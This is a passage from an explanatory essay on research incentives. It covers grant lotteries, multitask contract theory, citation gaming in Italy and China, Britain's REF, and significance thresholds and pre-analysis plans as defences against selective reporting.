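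If defendants know the evidence, the judge must try half of those who plead innocent to deter guilty defendants from pleading innocent too, so a quarter of all cases go to trial. If the evidence is secret, guilty defendants know only that it probably points to them. The judge can then try three quarters of those who plead innocent when the evidence is against them, and nobody else, so only an eighth of cases go to trial. But the judge can hold just as few trials without secrecy by acquitting a quarter of guilty defendants when the evidence is against them and all of them when it isn't. Half of the guilty still go free, and none of them gains by lying.

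Applicants whose appeals are sure to fail lose nothing by trying. A funder might need a small penalty for failed appeals to deter people who overrate their own work.

Some funders can judge a project only after paying for it. Carnehl and colleagues apply a model by Tymofiy Mylovanov and Andriy Zapechelnyuk in which the funder eventually learns the winner's merit and can punish a false claim, for example by ending the grant early. With enough applicants, the funder does best to shortlist everyone who claims to be above a threshold, along with a random share of those who admit they are below it, and draw the winner from the shortlist. If the punishment takes away 60% of the benefit of winning, weak applicants who tell the truth must have at least a 40% chance of being shortlisted, or they would do better to lie and accept the punishment.

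### Why competition wastes effort

The second argument for lotteries concerns the time applicants spend on proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a survey in which academics at leading US universities spent 19% of their research time on grant proposals. In their model, researchers decide how much work to put into a proposal, and that work takes time away from research. It is easier to write a strong proposal for a good idea than for a poor one, so the funder can use proposals to find good ideas, but it has no other use for the proposals.

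In the paper's main example, projects are worth between 0.25 and 1, and less valuable ones are more common. If reviewers rank proposals perfectly and 15% of researchers can win, the winners are those with projects worth more than about 0.71. A researcher just below that line would give up almost 0.71 worth of research to get a grant, so the winners have to write proposals strong enough that competing with them isn't worthwhile. If 45% could win, the line would fall to 0.50, and the winners wouldn't have to work as hard.

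Now suppose the funder has money for 15%, but lets the best 45% into a lottery. Each has a one in three chance, so each is willing to do only a third as much work. Three times as many people write proposals, so the work per grant is the same as in a competition that 45% can win. Gross and Bergstrom's formulas give these averages per grant:

| | Value of the project | Research lost to writing | Net gain |
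|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, 15% win | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Competition, 45% win | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Lottery, 45% qualify and 15% win | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The lottery funds less valuable projects than the competition does, but the time it saves more than makes up for this. Its advantage grows if researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige. If these are worth an extra 0.25 to the winner, the competition displaces research worth 0.85 per grant, which is more than the funded projects are worth. The lottery still has a net gain of 0.09.

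Real reviewers make mistakes, so applicants have less to gain from polishing a proposal that is already good, and they waste less effort doing so. But a competition must still become less efficient as the number of grants falls towards one, while a lottery's efficiency depends only on how many people qualify.

The model also implies that simpler forms won't save much time, since applicants will compete in whatever space they have. In 2014, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its applications, and researchers spent more time on them.

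Gross and Bergstrom caution that the size of the lottery's advantage in their examples is only an illustration, because they didn't take the numbers from data. They also acknowledge that they leave out the cost of reviewing and assume that switching to a lottery doesn't change which ideas researchers have to offer.

### What chance can spoil

A lottery can change who applies. In Adda and Ottaviani's model, making success depend less on merit encourages people with weaker projects to apply. The best researchers, who could have won an ordinary competition, may also apply elsewhere. But Gross and Bergstrom suggest that a lottery might attract people with unconventional ideas who would otherwise expect to be rejected.

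A lottery also weakens the motive to improve a proposal, which is good only if the extra work would have been wasted. Gross and Bergstrom assume that researchers recover a third of their effort because writing sharpens their ideas. Raising this fraction wouldn't reduce the waste in their model, since researchers would put more work into proposals until their unrecovered effort was the same as before. But Carnehl and colleagues cite Kyle Myers's argument that a lottery may not improve matters if competing for grants produces ideas or clearer explanations that other people can also use.

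A lottery is more attractive when applicants can make a weak project look strong but can't improve it. Carnehl and colleagues discuss a model by Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta in which the best rule sometimes uses a lottery to limit how much applicants gain by embellishing. The rule still allows some embellishment, because people with better ideas find it easier to write an impressive proposal, so even an embellished proposal contains some information. The choice between a lottery and a tough standard therefore depends partly on whether extra work on an application improves the research or only how it is presented.

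*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* raises a simpler objection, that a clearly better proposal can lose to a clearly worse one if all proposals above a threshold have the same chance. Funders can reduce this risk by funding the best proposals outright and drawing lots only among those near the cut-off. Gross and Bergstrom also consider a three-tier lottery, in which proposals in the top tier are three times as likely to win as those in the bottom tier. In their example, this lottery falls between a competition and a simple lottery in both waste and the value of the winning proposals.

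### Do lotteries save work?

A funder saves the most work by drawing lots before anyone writes a full proposal. The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education did this in 2023 and 2024 for a scheme that funds new ideas in university teaching. In 2024 it received 6,033 expressions of interest, each up to 1,500 characters (about half a page). It drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible ones and invited those applicants to submit full proposals. Reviewers then assessed 461 proposals, and the foundation funded 152.

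Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, surveyed applicants and reviewers about their working hours. They estimate that the process cost €4.2 million, or 8.4% of the scheme's budget. An ordinary call with full proposals from the start would have cost about €13.1 million, or 26.3%.

The second figure is a guess about a hypothetical call without the lottery. It relies on applicants' statements about whether they would have written a full proposal in that case, and on the hours spent by people who had already won an invitation and had about a 30% chance of a grant. Applicants with a chance of only a few per cent might have written less or given up.

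In a survey by Luebber and colleagues, applicants and their collaborators reported spending almost 11 hours on each half-page expression of interest, compared with 72 on a full proposal. If those answers were typical, the expressions of interest took about 65,000 hours in total and the full proposals about 33,000. This suggests that the total work depends heavily on how many people apply, although Luebber and colleagues say it depends mainly on how many applicants the funder draws. Since the quality of the texts did not affect the lottery, much of the work on them was probably unnecessary, and a shorter form could have saved even more time.

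A lottery held after review saves much less work. Wonkhe points out that finding the proposals near the cut-off has many of the inefficiencies of ordinary review. The British Academy introduced its lottery partly to reduce the burden on assessors, but the scheme then attracted many more applicants for them to assess.

### Do they widen access?

The British Academy began its trial in 2022 with grants of up to £10,000 for research in the humanities and social sciences. Experts check each proposal against a quality threshold, and a lottery picks the winners from the proposals that pass, which are about half of the total. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the share of applicants who were not white rose from 25% to 35% over the first four rounds, and their share of the winners rose from 19% to 34%.

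Even if the old gap in success rates had remained, the new mix of applicants would have raised the share of non-white winners to about 27%. The rest of the rise came from the gap almost disappearing. A lottery treats everyone in it equally, but success rates could still differ between groups if the expert check favours some of them.

Applications might have changed even without the lottery, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes before and after the switch. They found that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that applications to both kinds of scheme would otherwise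 have followed similar trends. The Academy has extended its trial to 2028, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025), and doesn't seem to have published a full analysis yet.

In the German scheme, women made up 40.8% of applicants in 2022, before the lottery, and about 45% in each of the next two years. Their share of the winners rose from 38% to about 47%. But in 2022 the foundation had accepted only the first 600 proposals to arrive. That favours people who can set other commitments aside to write quickly, so ending the rule might have helped women even without a lottery. The foundation also added a second expert reviewer for each proposal when it introduced the lottery. The rise among winners is also statistically uncertain. Luebber and colleagues tested only for an increase, and a standard test for a change in either direction would not have been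 significant at the usual 5% level in either year.

A single lottery draw can also mislead evaluators. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council used partial randomisation in its Pushing the Frontiers scheme. UKRI (2025) found some evidence that the results were less biased than those of earlier schemes, but the difference was small and depended heavily on which proposals happened to win. Evaluators can avoid this problem by calculating each group's chance of winning instead of counting the winners.

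### Do they lead to better science?

Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which support risky and innovative projects. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, compared shortlisted researchers who won the draw with those who lost, following 88 people for an average of 3.8 years. HERC, the University of Oxford's health economics centre, describes the results as inconclusive on whether funding affected later research output.

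The lottery made the winners and losers comparable, so the study could test whether a grant helps the person who gets it. Even a clear result would not have shown that lotteries choose better projects than panels do, because that would require comparing the people funded by each method.

The German evaluation can't settle this question either, because Finn Luebber and colleagues weren't allowed to read the proposals. Reviewers said the quality was about what they had expected, but they saw only proposals from applicants who had won the draw, which excluded more than 90% of eligible ideas. In Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025), Sören Krach, one of the evaluators, acknowledged that such a lottery could miss some great ideas. Luebber replied that there is hardly any evidence that ordinary peer review is better at finding them.

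Drawing lots only near the cut-off risks less than drawing them more widely. Wonkhe objects that even a gap of 0.2 marks suggests some difference between two proposals. In the Volkswagen trial, an average of ten reviews was typically off by about 0.4 points, so a gap of 0.2 there would have been mostly noise. The higher-scoring proposal would still have been slightly more likely to be better. A lottery among near-ties therefore gives up a little expected quality and needs some other benefit to justify it.

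The UK Metascience Unit ran simulations and trials of this kind of lottery and concluded in 2025 that there was not enough evidence to call partial randomisation a highly effective funding tool. A direct test would assign similar calls at random to a panel or a lottery and compare the resulting research, but it would probably need many years of follow-up and far more than 88 researchers.

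## Rewarding publication and citation counts

Funders award grants before the research is done, but governments and universities also reward researchers afterwards, through promotions, bonuses and budgets. Many of them base these rewards on counts of papers or citations. Counting takes little work, and it avoids the disagreement among reviewers that made the Volkswagen Foundation's results unstable. But a count covers only part of what researchers do, and they can often raise it without doing anything useful.

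### When only one of two tasks is measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay people who divide their effort among several tasks. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, writing and anything else the tests left out.

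Suppose a researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, dividing the time between writing papers and checking that the results are right. The university can count the papers but can't observe the checking. Unchecked papers are worthless, so let the value of the work be the hours of writing multiplied by the hours of checking. An even split maximizes this value, and the researcher doesn't care how the time is divided, so the university asks for an even split.

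| | Hours writing | Hours checking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Salary plus a tiny bonus per paper | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Salary plus a large bonus per paper | 50 | 0 | 0 |

An hour of writing is no more tiring than an hour of checking, but only writing earns the bonus. The researcher therefore gains by spending every hour on writing, however small the bonus is. A larger bonus leads the researcher to work longer, but the extra hours also go into writing.

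Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed salary is the best contract when one task is counted and another is not measured, even if the count is perfectly accurate. Their proof assumes that the work has no value without the unmeasured task, that each hour spent on one task is taken from the other, and that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

If the tasks compete less directly, some bonus may be worthwhile. For a researcher who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the bonus for an hour of writing at

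*B*ₘ − *B*ᵤ × *d*

where *B*ₘ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *B*ᵤ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and *d* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose an hour of writing is worth 10 and an hour of checking is worth 8.

- If each extra hour of writing displaces half an hour of checking, the best bonus is 6.
- If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is 2.
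- If it displaces a full hour and checking is worth 12, the best bonus is −2, so the university should pay people to publish less.
- If writing makes checking easier, so that each hour of writing leads to an extra half-hour of checking, the best bonus is 14, more than the writing itself is worth.

If the researcher dislikes risk and the count depends partly on luck, the best bonus is closer to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job between two people. If a statistician on a fixed salary did all the checking, the university could safely pay the author by the paper.

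### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Soon afterwards, the social scientist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more a number matters for decisions, the more people will corrupt it and distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

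The multitask model shows how both can happen. Suppose three researchers spend 10, 15 and 20 hours a week writing and the same time checking, and their work is worth 100, 225 and 400. The university notices that people who write more also do more valuable work, and starts paying by the paper. The three now spend all their time writing, for 20, 30 and 40 hours, and check nothing. The number of papers doubles, but it no longer predicts the value of anyone's work, which is now zero. The payment changed how people work, as Campbell warned, and this broke the pattern the university had relied on, which was Goodhart's warning.

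Researchers can also inflate their publication and citation counts without changing how they do research, by dividing one study into three papers or citing themselves more often. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a designer should weaken the reward for a measure that people can manipulate in wasteful ways.

Neither law predicts how large these effects will be, and the evidence from countries that have tried rewarding counts is mixed.

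### Italy's citation thresholds

Since 2012, Italian academics have needed a national qualification before they can apply to become associate or full professors. Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues write in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions* that citation metrics were introduced in response to legitimate concerns about merit in academic hiring. In the sciences and engineering, the government's evaluation agency looks at a candidate's number of articles, number of citations and *h-index*, the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Under the original rules, candidates had to beat the median for people already holding the rank on two of these three metrics. A committee of five then made the final decision.

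The agency counts self-citations. Suppose the median h-index is 9, and a candidate has nine well-cited papers and a tenth with eight citations. If the candidate cites the tenth paper in their next two articles, their h-index rises from 9 to 10 and they pass. The agency recalculates the thresholds for each round, so if enough professors pad their citations, the median rises and candidates who don't pad theirs fall behind. Professors have a reason to pad their citations because they must pass thresholds themselves to sit on the committees.

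Seeber and colleagues found that after the rule came in, self-citations rose strongly among assistant professors, associate professors and scientists with relatively few citations, the groups with the most to gain from self-citing. This is good evidence of gaming, because a general change in citing habits would probably have affected full professors just as much.

Counting self-citations does not catch citations between friends. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) therefore uses a broader measure, *inwardness*. This is the percentage of citations to a country's papers that come from papers with at least one author in that country. The study compared Italy with ten other rich countries. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% for papers published in 2000 to 30.7% for those published in 2016, with most of the increase after 2008.

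| | Rise in inwardness, 2000–2008 (percentage points) | Rise in inwardness, 2008–2016 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Average of the ten countries other than Italy | 1.2 | 3.6 |

After 2008, Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields. If gaming explains the whole gap between Italy and the average of the other countries, about 6% of the citations to Italian papers from 2016 would not exist without it.

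The rise began around 2010, although the government announced the rules in 2011. Baccini and colleagues explain that each year's figure includes all later citations to that year's papers, so padding in 2012 would raise the figure for 2009. They also rule out a surge in international collaboration as the cause. Such a surge would have increased inwardness because a paper by Italian and French authors can collect domestic citations in both countries. But Italy collaborated less than almost any other European country in the study, and its collaboration rate didn't rise unusually fast.

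They can't rule out every innocent explanation. Italian researchers may have moved towards topics that mainly interest other Italians, though it would be odd for nearly every field to do so at once. Countries that publish more also tend to cite themselves more, because they have more papers to cite. If the thresholds led Italians to write more papers, inwardness would have risen even if nobody added unnecessary citations.

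*The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) rejects the charge of gaming altogether and credits the evaluations with increasing the impact of Italian research. But it relies on a database of the world's 100,000 most-cited scientists, who seldom need extra self-citations to pass a threshold. Seeber and colleagues found that less-cited scientists padded their counts with self-citations, and such a database would leave out most of these scientists.

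### Cash for papers in China

Around 1990, the physics department at Nanjing University began paying its researchers $25 for each paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science, a citation database. Other Chinese universities copied the idea. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers 168 natural-science bonus policies that 100 universities issued between 1999 and 2016. The bonuses ranged from $30 to $165,000 per paper. At universities with policies dating back to 2008, the average payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $26,212 that year to $43,783 in 2016. The average professor's salary was about $8,600 a year, even after adjustment for China's lower prices.

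How people could game a bonus depended on its design. Some universities paid the same amount for every indexed paper, which rewarded researchers for splitting their work into as many papers as possible. A professor at Heilongjiang University found new crystal structures in his laboratory and reported them one after another. Between 2004 and 2009 he published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of all the bonuses the university paid.

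Most universities later paid more for papers in journals with high *impact factors*, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's articles on average. In 2016, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* earned about $3,500 on average, and one in the less selective *PLOS One* about $980. At these rates, an author would earn less by splitting one strong paper into three weaker ones. But these bonuses are based on the journal's average, which is a poor guide to any one article in it. About 70% of the policies paid only the first author, which gave the other authors less reason to help.

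Quan and colleagues call the bonuses successful because Chinese publications grew so quickly, but they didn't test whether the bonuses caused the growth. Between 1995 and 2013, China's output of indexed papers rose about 18-fold while its spending on research and development rose 34-fold, so the extra spending might explain all of the extra papers.

### Do bonuses produce better papers or just more submissions?

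At 2016 bonus rates, even a 1% chance of publishing in *Science* was worth about $440 to a Chinese author. If *Science* rejected the paper, the author would lose only some time and could send it to another journal. Large bonuses for publishing in prestigious journals therefore encourage people to submit papers that have little chance of acceptance there.

Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, looked for this effect in the records of *Science*, which received 110,870 research papers between 2000 and 2009 and accepted 7.3% of them. They analysed submissions from 30 countries, 11 of which introduced new rewards for publishing during those years. They estimated how each country's numbers changed after its reform, controlling for research spending, permanent differences between countries and changes over time that affected all of them.

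| Reward | Countries | Change in submissions | Change in publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for each paper | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% |
| Promotion or salary | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |
| Funding for the university | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21% |

All three kinds of reward increased submissions, and cash increased them most. As The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011) points out, rejected papers move down from journal to journal and take up editors' and reviewers' time at each one.

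The figures for publications are much less certain. Only the 34% rise is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it depends on just two countries and falls to 24% after adjustments for international collaboration and the nationalities of the journal's editors. The true effect of cash could be anything from a fall of about 45% to a rise of about 75%, so the study doesn't show that cash failed to produce better papers, although people often cite it for that conclusion. Franzoni and colleagues also say they can't test causality, since each country may have changed other policies at the same time.

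Promotion might still be a better reward than cash. A promotion committee usually looks at several years of work, so one lucky acceptance matters less, and the committee can consider things that a bonus formula ignores.

### The dispute over Australia

In 1995 the Australian government added publication counts to the formula for part of its university funding. According to Butler's *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, the formula divided up the research component of universities' block grants, and researchers quickly worked out what a paper was worth. Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can* puts the value of a paper at between $761 and $1,061 over the following five years.

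In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Linda Butler argued that Australian researchers published more because funding rewarded publication counts. She reported that the country's share of the world's indexed papers had risen by 25% in a decade. Over roughly the same period, its citation impact fell from sixth among 11 countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and the gap to ninth place kept widening. The extra papers appeared disproportionately in less-cited journals. Her article made Australia's funding formula the standard example of rewarding quantity at the expense of quality.

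Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, redid the analysis with longer data series and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that the quantity and quality of Australian research improved after the reforms, and that even a reconstruction of Butler's own data gave little support to her claim. Butler replied in the same journal that they had misunderstood the Australian context. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, sets out the two positions and asks how they can differ so much.

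The fall from sixth to tenth place happened before publication counts entered the formula, so the formula can't have caused it unless universities anticipated the change. Butler's broader claim was about a growing culture of evaluation, which is harder to date. The later improvement is just as hard to attribute to the formula, because citation impact might have recovered for many other reasons. Nobody can observe what would have happened in Australia without the reform.

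A fall in average impact wouldn't prove that the policy did harm. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers with ten citations each. A new formula leads its researchers to write up another 25 minor results, which get five citations each. The average falls from ten to nine, but the total rises from 1,000 to 1,125, and nobody has done worse research. The policy does harm only if the minor papers take time away from better ones. The multitask model predicts this when the two compete for the same hours, but average citations don't show whether it happened.

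Norway gave more credit for papers in better publication channels, which should have discouraged researchers from publishing many minor papers. But in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017) dispute a claim that Norway's system worked better than Australia's, which simply counted publications.

### Which staff and papers count in Britain

In Britain's national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade a sample of each department's work, and the grades help determine the department's funding. Because the panels read the work, a department can't gain by publishing hundreds of minor papers. Departments have mostly gamed the system by choosing whose work to submit.

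| Exercise | Staff counted | Outputs per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Those the university chose | Normally four |
| 2021 | Everyone with significant responsibility for research | Between one and five, averaging 2.5 |
| 2029, as planned in 2023 | Average staff numbers over two years | No minimum or maximum |

Suppose a department in 2014 had five researchers whose work would score 4 and five whose work would score 2. Submitting only the first five, instead of all ten, would raise its average from 3 to 4. In England, the department would lose no funding by doing this, because work that scored 2 brought in no money. Universities could also hire a well-known researcher just before the deadline and submit papers that researcher had written elsewhere.

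The limit of four outputs reduced the pressure to publish constantly, but the deadline encouraged researchers to rush. According to Times Higher Education's *In response*, about 25% of the outputs submitted in 2014 dated from the final year and about 10% from the first, whereas an even spread over six years would have put about 17% in each. The uneven spread suggests that some researchers hurried, although universities may also have preferred to submit newer work.

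The 2021 rules stopped universities from leaving out researchers with weaker work, but gave them a reason to move those people to teaching-only contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports dividing jobs this way if it suits the work, but here a university could change the contract just to improve its score. The rules also put less pressure on most individuals. A department of ten needed 25 outputs, so four people could supply 19 of them while the other six supplied one each. A university could also submit papers by people who had since left. This reduced the damage to its score when a strong researcher moved, but the new employer could still gain by hiring one.

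Averaging staff numbers over two years, as planned for 2029, would make last-minute hiring less useful. Removing the limits on individuals would reduce the pressure on each researcher to produce something for the exercise, but would let a department rely on a handful of people. After a pause in 2025, the funding bodies decided to give 55% of the marks to research outputs, 25% to wider impact, and 20% to strategy, people and the research environment. Universities can raise their marks in the last category by treating researchers better or by describing their policies more impressively. They are still preparing their submissions in 2026, so it's too early to know which they will do.

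Even with better rules for choosing staff and papers, the exercise may affect research as a whole. *Imbalancing the academy* argues that successive British assessments have concentrated money in a small elite and put unconventional ideas at risk.

### China's retreat from counting papers

In February 2020, two Chinese ministries told universities to stop paying bonuses for individual papers and to stop basing hiring and promotion directly on publication counts and impact factors. For basic research, they wanted evaluators to read a small number of representative works, at least a third of them from Chinese journals.

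If a researcher may submit only five papers, 279 short reports on crystals are worth no more than the best five. An extra paper helps only if it's better than one of those already chosen, so researchers have less reason to split their results across papers and more reason to attempt something ambitious. But somebody has to judge the five papers, so knowing the judges becomes more valuable. The quota for Chinese journals also gives their editors more power over careers.

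The ban on bonuses is hard to enforce. Quan and colleagues found that some universities kept their bonus policies confidential even when bonuses were allowed, and a university could replace a bonus with a salary supplement or research allowance of about the same amount. Universities also still have a reason to want publications and citations, because both raise their rankings. In 2016, the least prestigious group of universities paid about four times as much for a *PLOS One* paper as the most prestigious group did. Universities that need to climb the rankings would probably lose the most by obeying the ministries.

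### The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment

Hundreds of universities, funders and academies have signed the voluntary agreement of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which began in Europe in 2022. They promise to judge research mainly by expert assessment, use numbers only in support, and stop using journal impact factors and h-indexes inappropriately. They also agree to recognise work that publication counts miss, such as reviewing, mentoring and sharing data.

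In terms of the multitask model, CoARA tries to measure more of the tasks and weaken the reward for the one that is easiest to count, which reduces the gain from padding citations or chasing prestigious journals. However, evaluators learn about many of the newly recognised tasks only from candidates' own descriptions. A long list of mentored students is weak evidence of good mentoring, and a skilled writer can make ordinary service sound remarkable.

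The agreement also lets each member decide which uses of metrics are inappropriate, and a university that signs but changes nothing is not fined. A university that acts alone may worry about falling in the rankings or about its researchers' chances of getting jobs with employers that still count papers. Joining with others reduces that worry only if the others keep their promises. Members have until the end of 2027, or five years after signing, to complete one round of reviewing and revising their methods, so in 2026 there is little basis for judging the results.

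### Expert judgement can be gamed too

The case for metrics rests largely on the faults of expert committees. A committee of five can reach a decision with three votes, so a candidate with a powerful patron may need only three favours. Those favours are hard to detect, whereas anyone with access to a citation database can count self-citations. Experts can also favour candidates from a famous university or with a famous supervisor without meaning to. Hiding authors' names can reduce this bias in reviews of grant proposals and papers, but a promotion committee has to know who the candidate is.

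A publication requirement at least makes it harder to appoint a professor's protégé who has published nothing. Citations also come from many people, most of whom have no stake in the candidate's career. Inflating a citation count takes time and, in a citation club, the cooperation of others.

Baccini and colleagues object that combining numbers with judgement doesn't prevent gaming. Italy used three indicators instead of one and gave a committee the final say, but citation patterns still changed. This is a fair warning against assuming that a mixed system is safe, but it doesn't show that Italy would have done better by leaving everything to committees. Finding that out would require comparing the people appointed before and after the reform, which neither the study of inwardness nor the study of self-citations did.

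Some of Italy's problems came from details that are easy to change. Excluding self-citations would remove the simplest way to game the counts, though it wouldn't stop citation clubs. A fixed, lower threshold would also help. When candidates have to beat the median of current professors, a few extra citations can determine whether many of them pass, and everyone's padding raises the threshold for the next round. A low minimum would still exclude people with almost no record, but most candidates would already meet it and gain nothing by inflating their numbers.

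The committee would then have to choose among the rest by reading their work. That takes more time than counting, and it gives candidates with good connections another chance to use them. A university could limit the influence of connections by choosing outside judges at random, so that candidates wouldn't know in advance whose favour to seek.

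## Publication rules that discourage selective reporting

Counting papers rewards whatever journals will publish, and journals have long preferred studies that find an effect. The usual standard is a significance test. The researcher calculates the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect, and the result passes if this probability is below a threshold, often 5%. Textbooks present the threshold as a limit on errors, but it also affects which studies people choose to run, because a 5% chance of passing by luck can be enough to make a study worth running.

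### The threshold that makes bluffing unprofitable

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models a regulator and a company that privately knows whether its drug works. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $200 million. With a 5% threshold, a useless drug passes one time in 20, so testing it brings in $10 million on average, the cost of the trial. At 10%, the company would make an average profit of $10 million by testing it, and at 4% it would lose $2 million. The regulator can therefore deter companies from testing drugs they know are useless by setting the threshold at or just below the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval.

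A stricter threshold would also deter bluffing, but it would reject more effective drugs. An effective drug with an 80% chance of passing a trial at a 5% threshold has only about a 46% chance of passing the same trial at 0.5%. For an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes last before approval, Tetenov puts the right threshold at around 15%, much looser than the usual 5%.

The threshold deters only companies that are almost certain their drug is useless. In the example, a company that thinks its drug has a 2% chance of working would still expect to profit from a trial at the 4% threshold.

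### When some drugs are worth far more than others

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show that whether companies profit from testing useless drugs depends on how much approval is worth. If a trial costs $10 million and the significance threshold is 5%, testing a useless drug loses a company $5 million on average when approval is worth $100 million, but gains it $40 million when approval is worth $1 billion. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and companies test them all, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

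They apply the same arithmetic to simplified versions of the rules at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. The last three columns show the average gain from testing a placebo, in millions of dollars.

| Approval requires | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Worth $10 billion | Worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.06% | −49 | −44 | +13 |
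| Success in one trial at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | +450 |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −1 | +444 | +4,900 |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The figures also depend on the cost of a trial. Bates and colleagues cite estimates from about $20 million to about $300 million, and they chose a low figure because a company planning to bluff would run the cheapest trial it could.

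A single threshold for all drugs has to be strict enough for the most profitable ones, which makes it needlessly strict for the rest. Bates and colleagues propose letting each company choose its threshold before the trial and capping its profit at the cost of the trial divided by that threshold. With a $10 million trial, passing at 5% would allow a profit of up to $200 million, and passing at 1% would allow up to $1 billion. Either way, a useless drug earns at most $10 million on average, which is the cost of the trial. The regulator doesn't need to know what each drug is worth, because a company whose drug could never earn more than $200 million gains nothing from the higher cap and picks 5%, while one that hopes for $1 billion picks 1%.

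The cap can also rise gradually with the strength of the evidence, as long as it averages no more than the cost of the trial when the drug is useless. Bates and colleagues prove that only contracts of this kind protect a regulator against the worst case when it doesn't know how common useless drugs are. If useless drugs vastly outnumber good ones, any rule that lets the useless ones make money does more harm than good. But the FDA doesn't cap profits, so in practice it can adjust only the evidence it demands.

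The same reasoning applies to studies that test several hypotheses at once. Suppose a $10 million trial tests five claims, each worth $200 million if it passes. At a 5% threshold, five false claims would bring in $50 million on average, so the regulator should lower the threshold to 1%. If each claim needed its own $10 million trial, the threshold could stay at 5%. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, show more generally that the case for lowering the threshold depends on how much of a study's cost stays the same when researchers add hypotheses.

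In academic research, the trial may be an online survey that takes two weeks. If a paper is worth a year's work to the author's career, the survey breaks even at about a 4% chance of a publishable result. Even a hopeless idea is then worth testing, because it has a 5% chance of a false positive. The author can also improve the odds by running several analyses and reporting the best one.

### Why researchers should commit beforehand

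In a *pre-analysis plan*, a researcher states, before seeing the data, which tests they will run. Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, point out that a person working alone would not need one, because they would gain nothing by misleading themselves. Plans become useful when a researcher wants a positive result, the reader wants the truth, and the reader can't tell what the researcher has left out.

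In their example, a researcher tries to run the same experiment at two sites. The first site has a 90% chance of producing data and the second a 50% chance. The researcher can't invent data, but can hide a disappointing result by claiming that the experiment produced no data. The table shows what their assumptions imply for four rules a reader might use, each with a nominal threshold of 5%. The last column assumes a real effect twice the typical error at one site.

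| Reader's rule | Chance of a positive result with no effect | Chance of detecting a real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the researcher reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Insist on results from both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
| Look only at the first site | 4.5% | 57% |
| Test the sites the researcher named beforehand | 4.8% | 72% |

In this example, the researcher knows in advance which sites will produce data. Asking the researcher to name them after the results are in would be pointless, because the researcher would name whichever sites looked best. Before then, the researcher has no reason to lie, because leaving out a working site wastes data and naming one that won't work guarantees failure.

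Selective reporting does more damage when there are more results to choose from. If there are ten possible results and no real effect, a reader who trusts whatever the researcher reports will still see an effect almost half the time. But a reader who insists on all ten will detect a real effect less than 5% of the time.

Kasy and Spiess prove that the best arrangement has two parts. The researcher first chooses any test that uses the full data and has at most a 5% chance of a false positive. The reader then runs that test and assumes the worst about anything missing. A researcher who isn't sure the second site will work should therefore write a plan that can succeed without it. The plan might test the first site alone and both sites together, with a threshold of 2.5% for each test. Allowing 5% for each would bring back the original problem, since the researcher could hide the second site's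 results whenever they were disappointing.

### Do researchers follow their plans?

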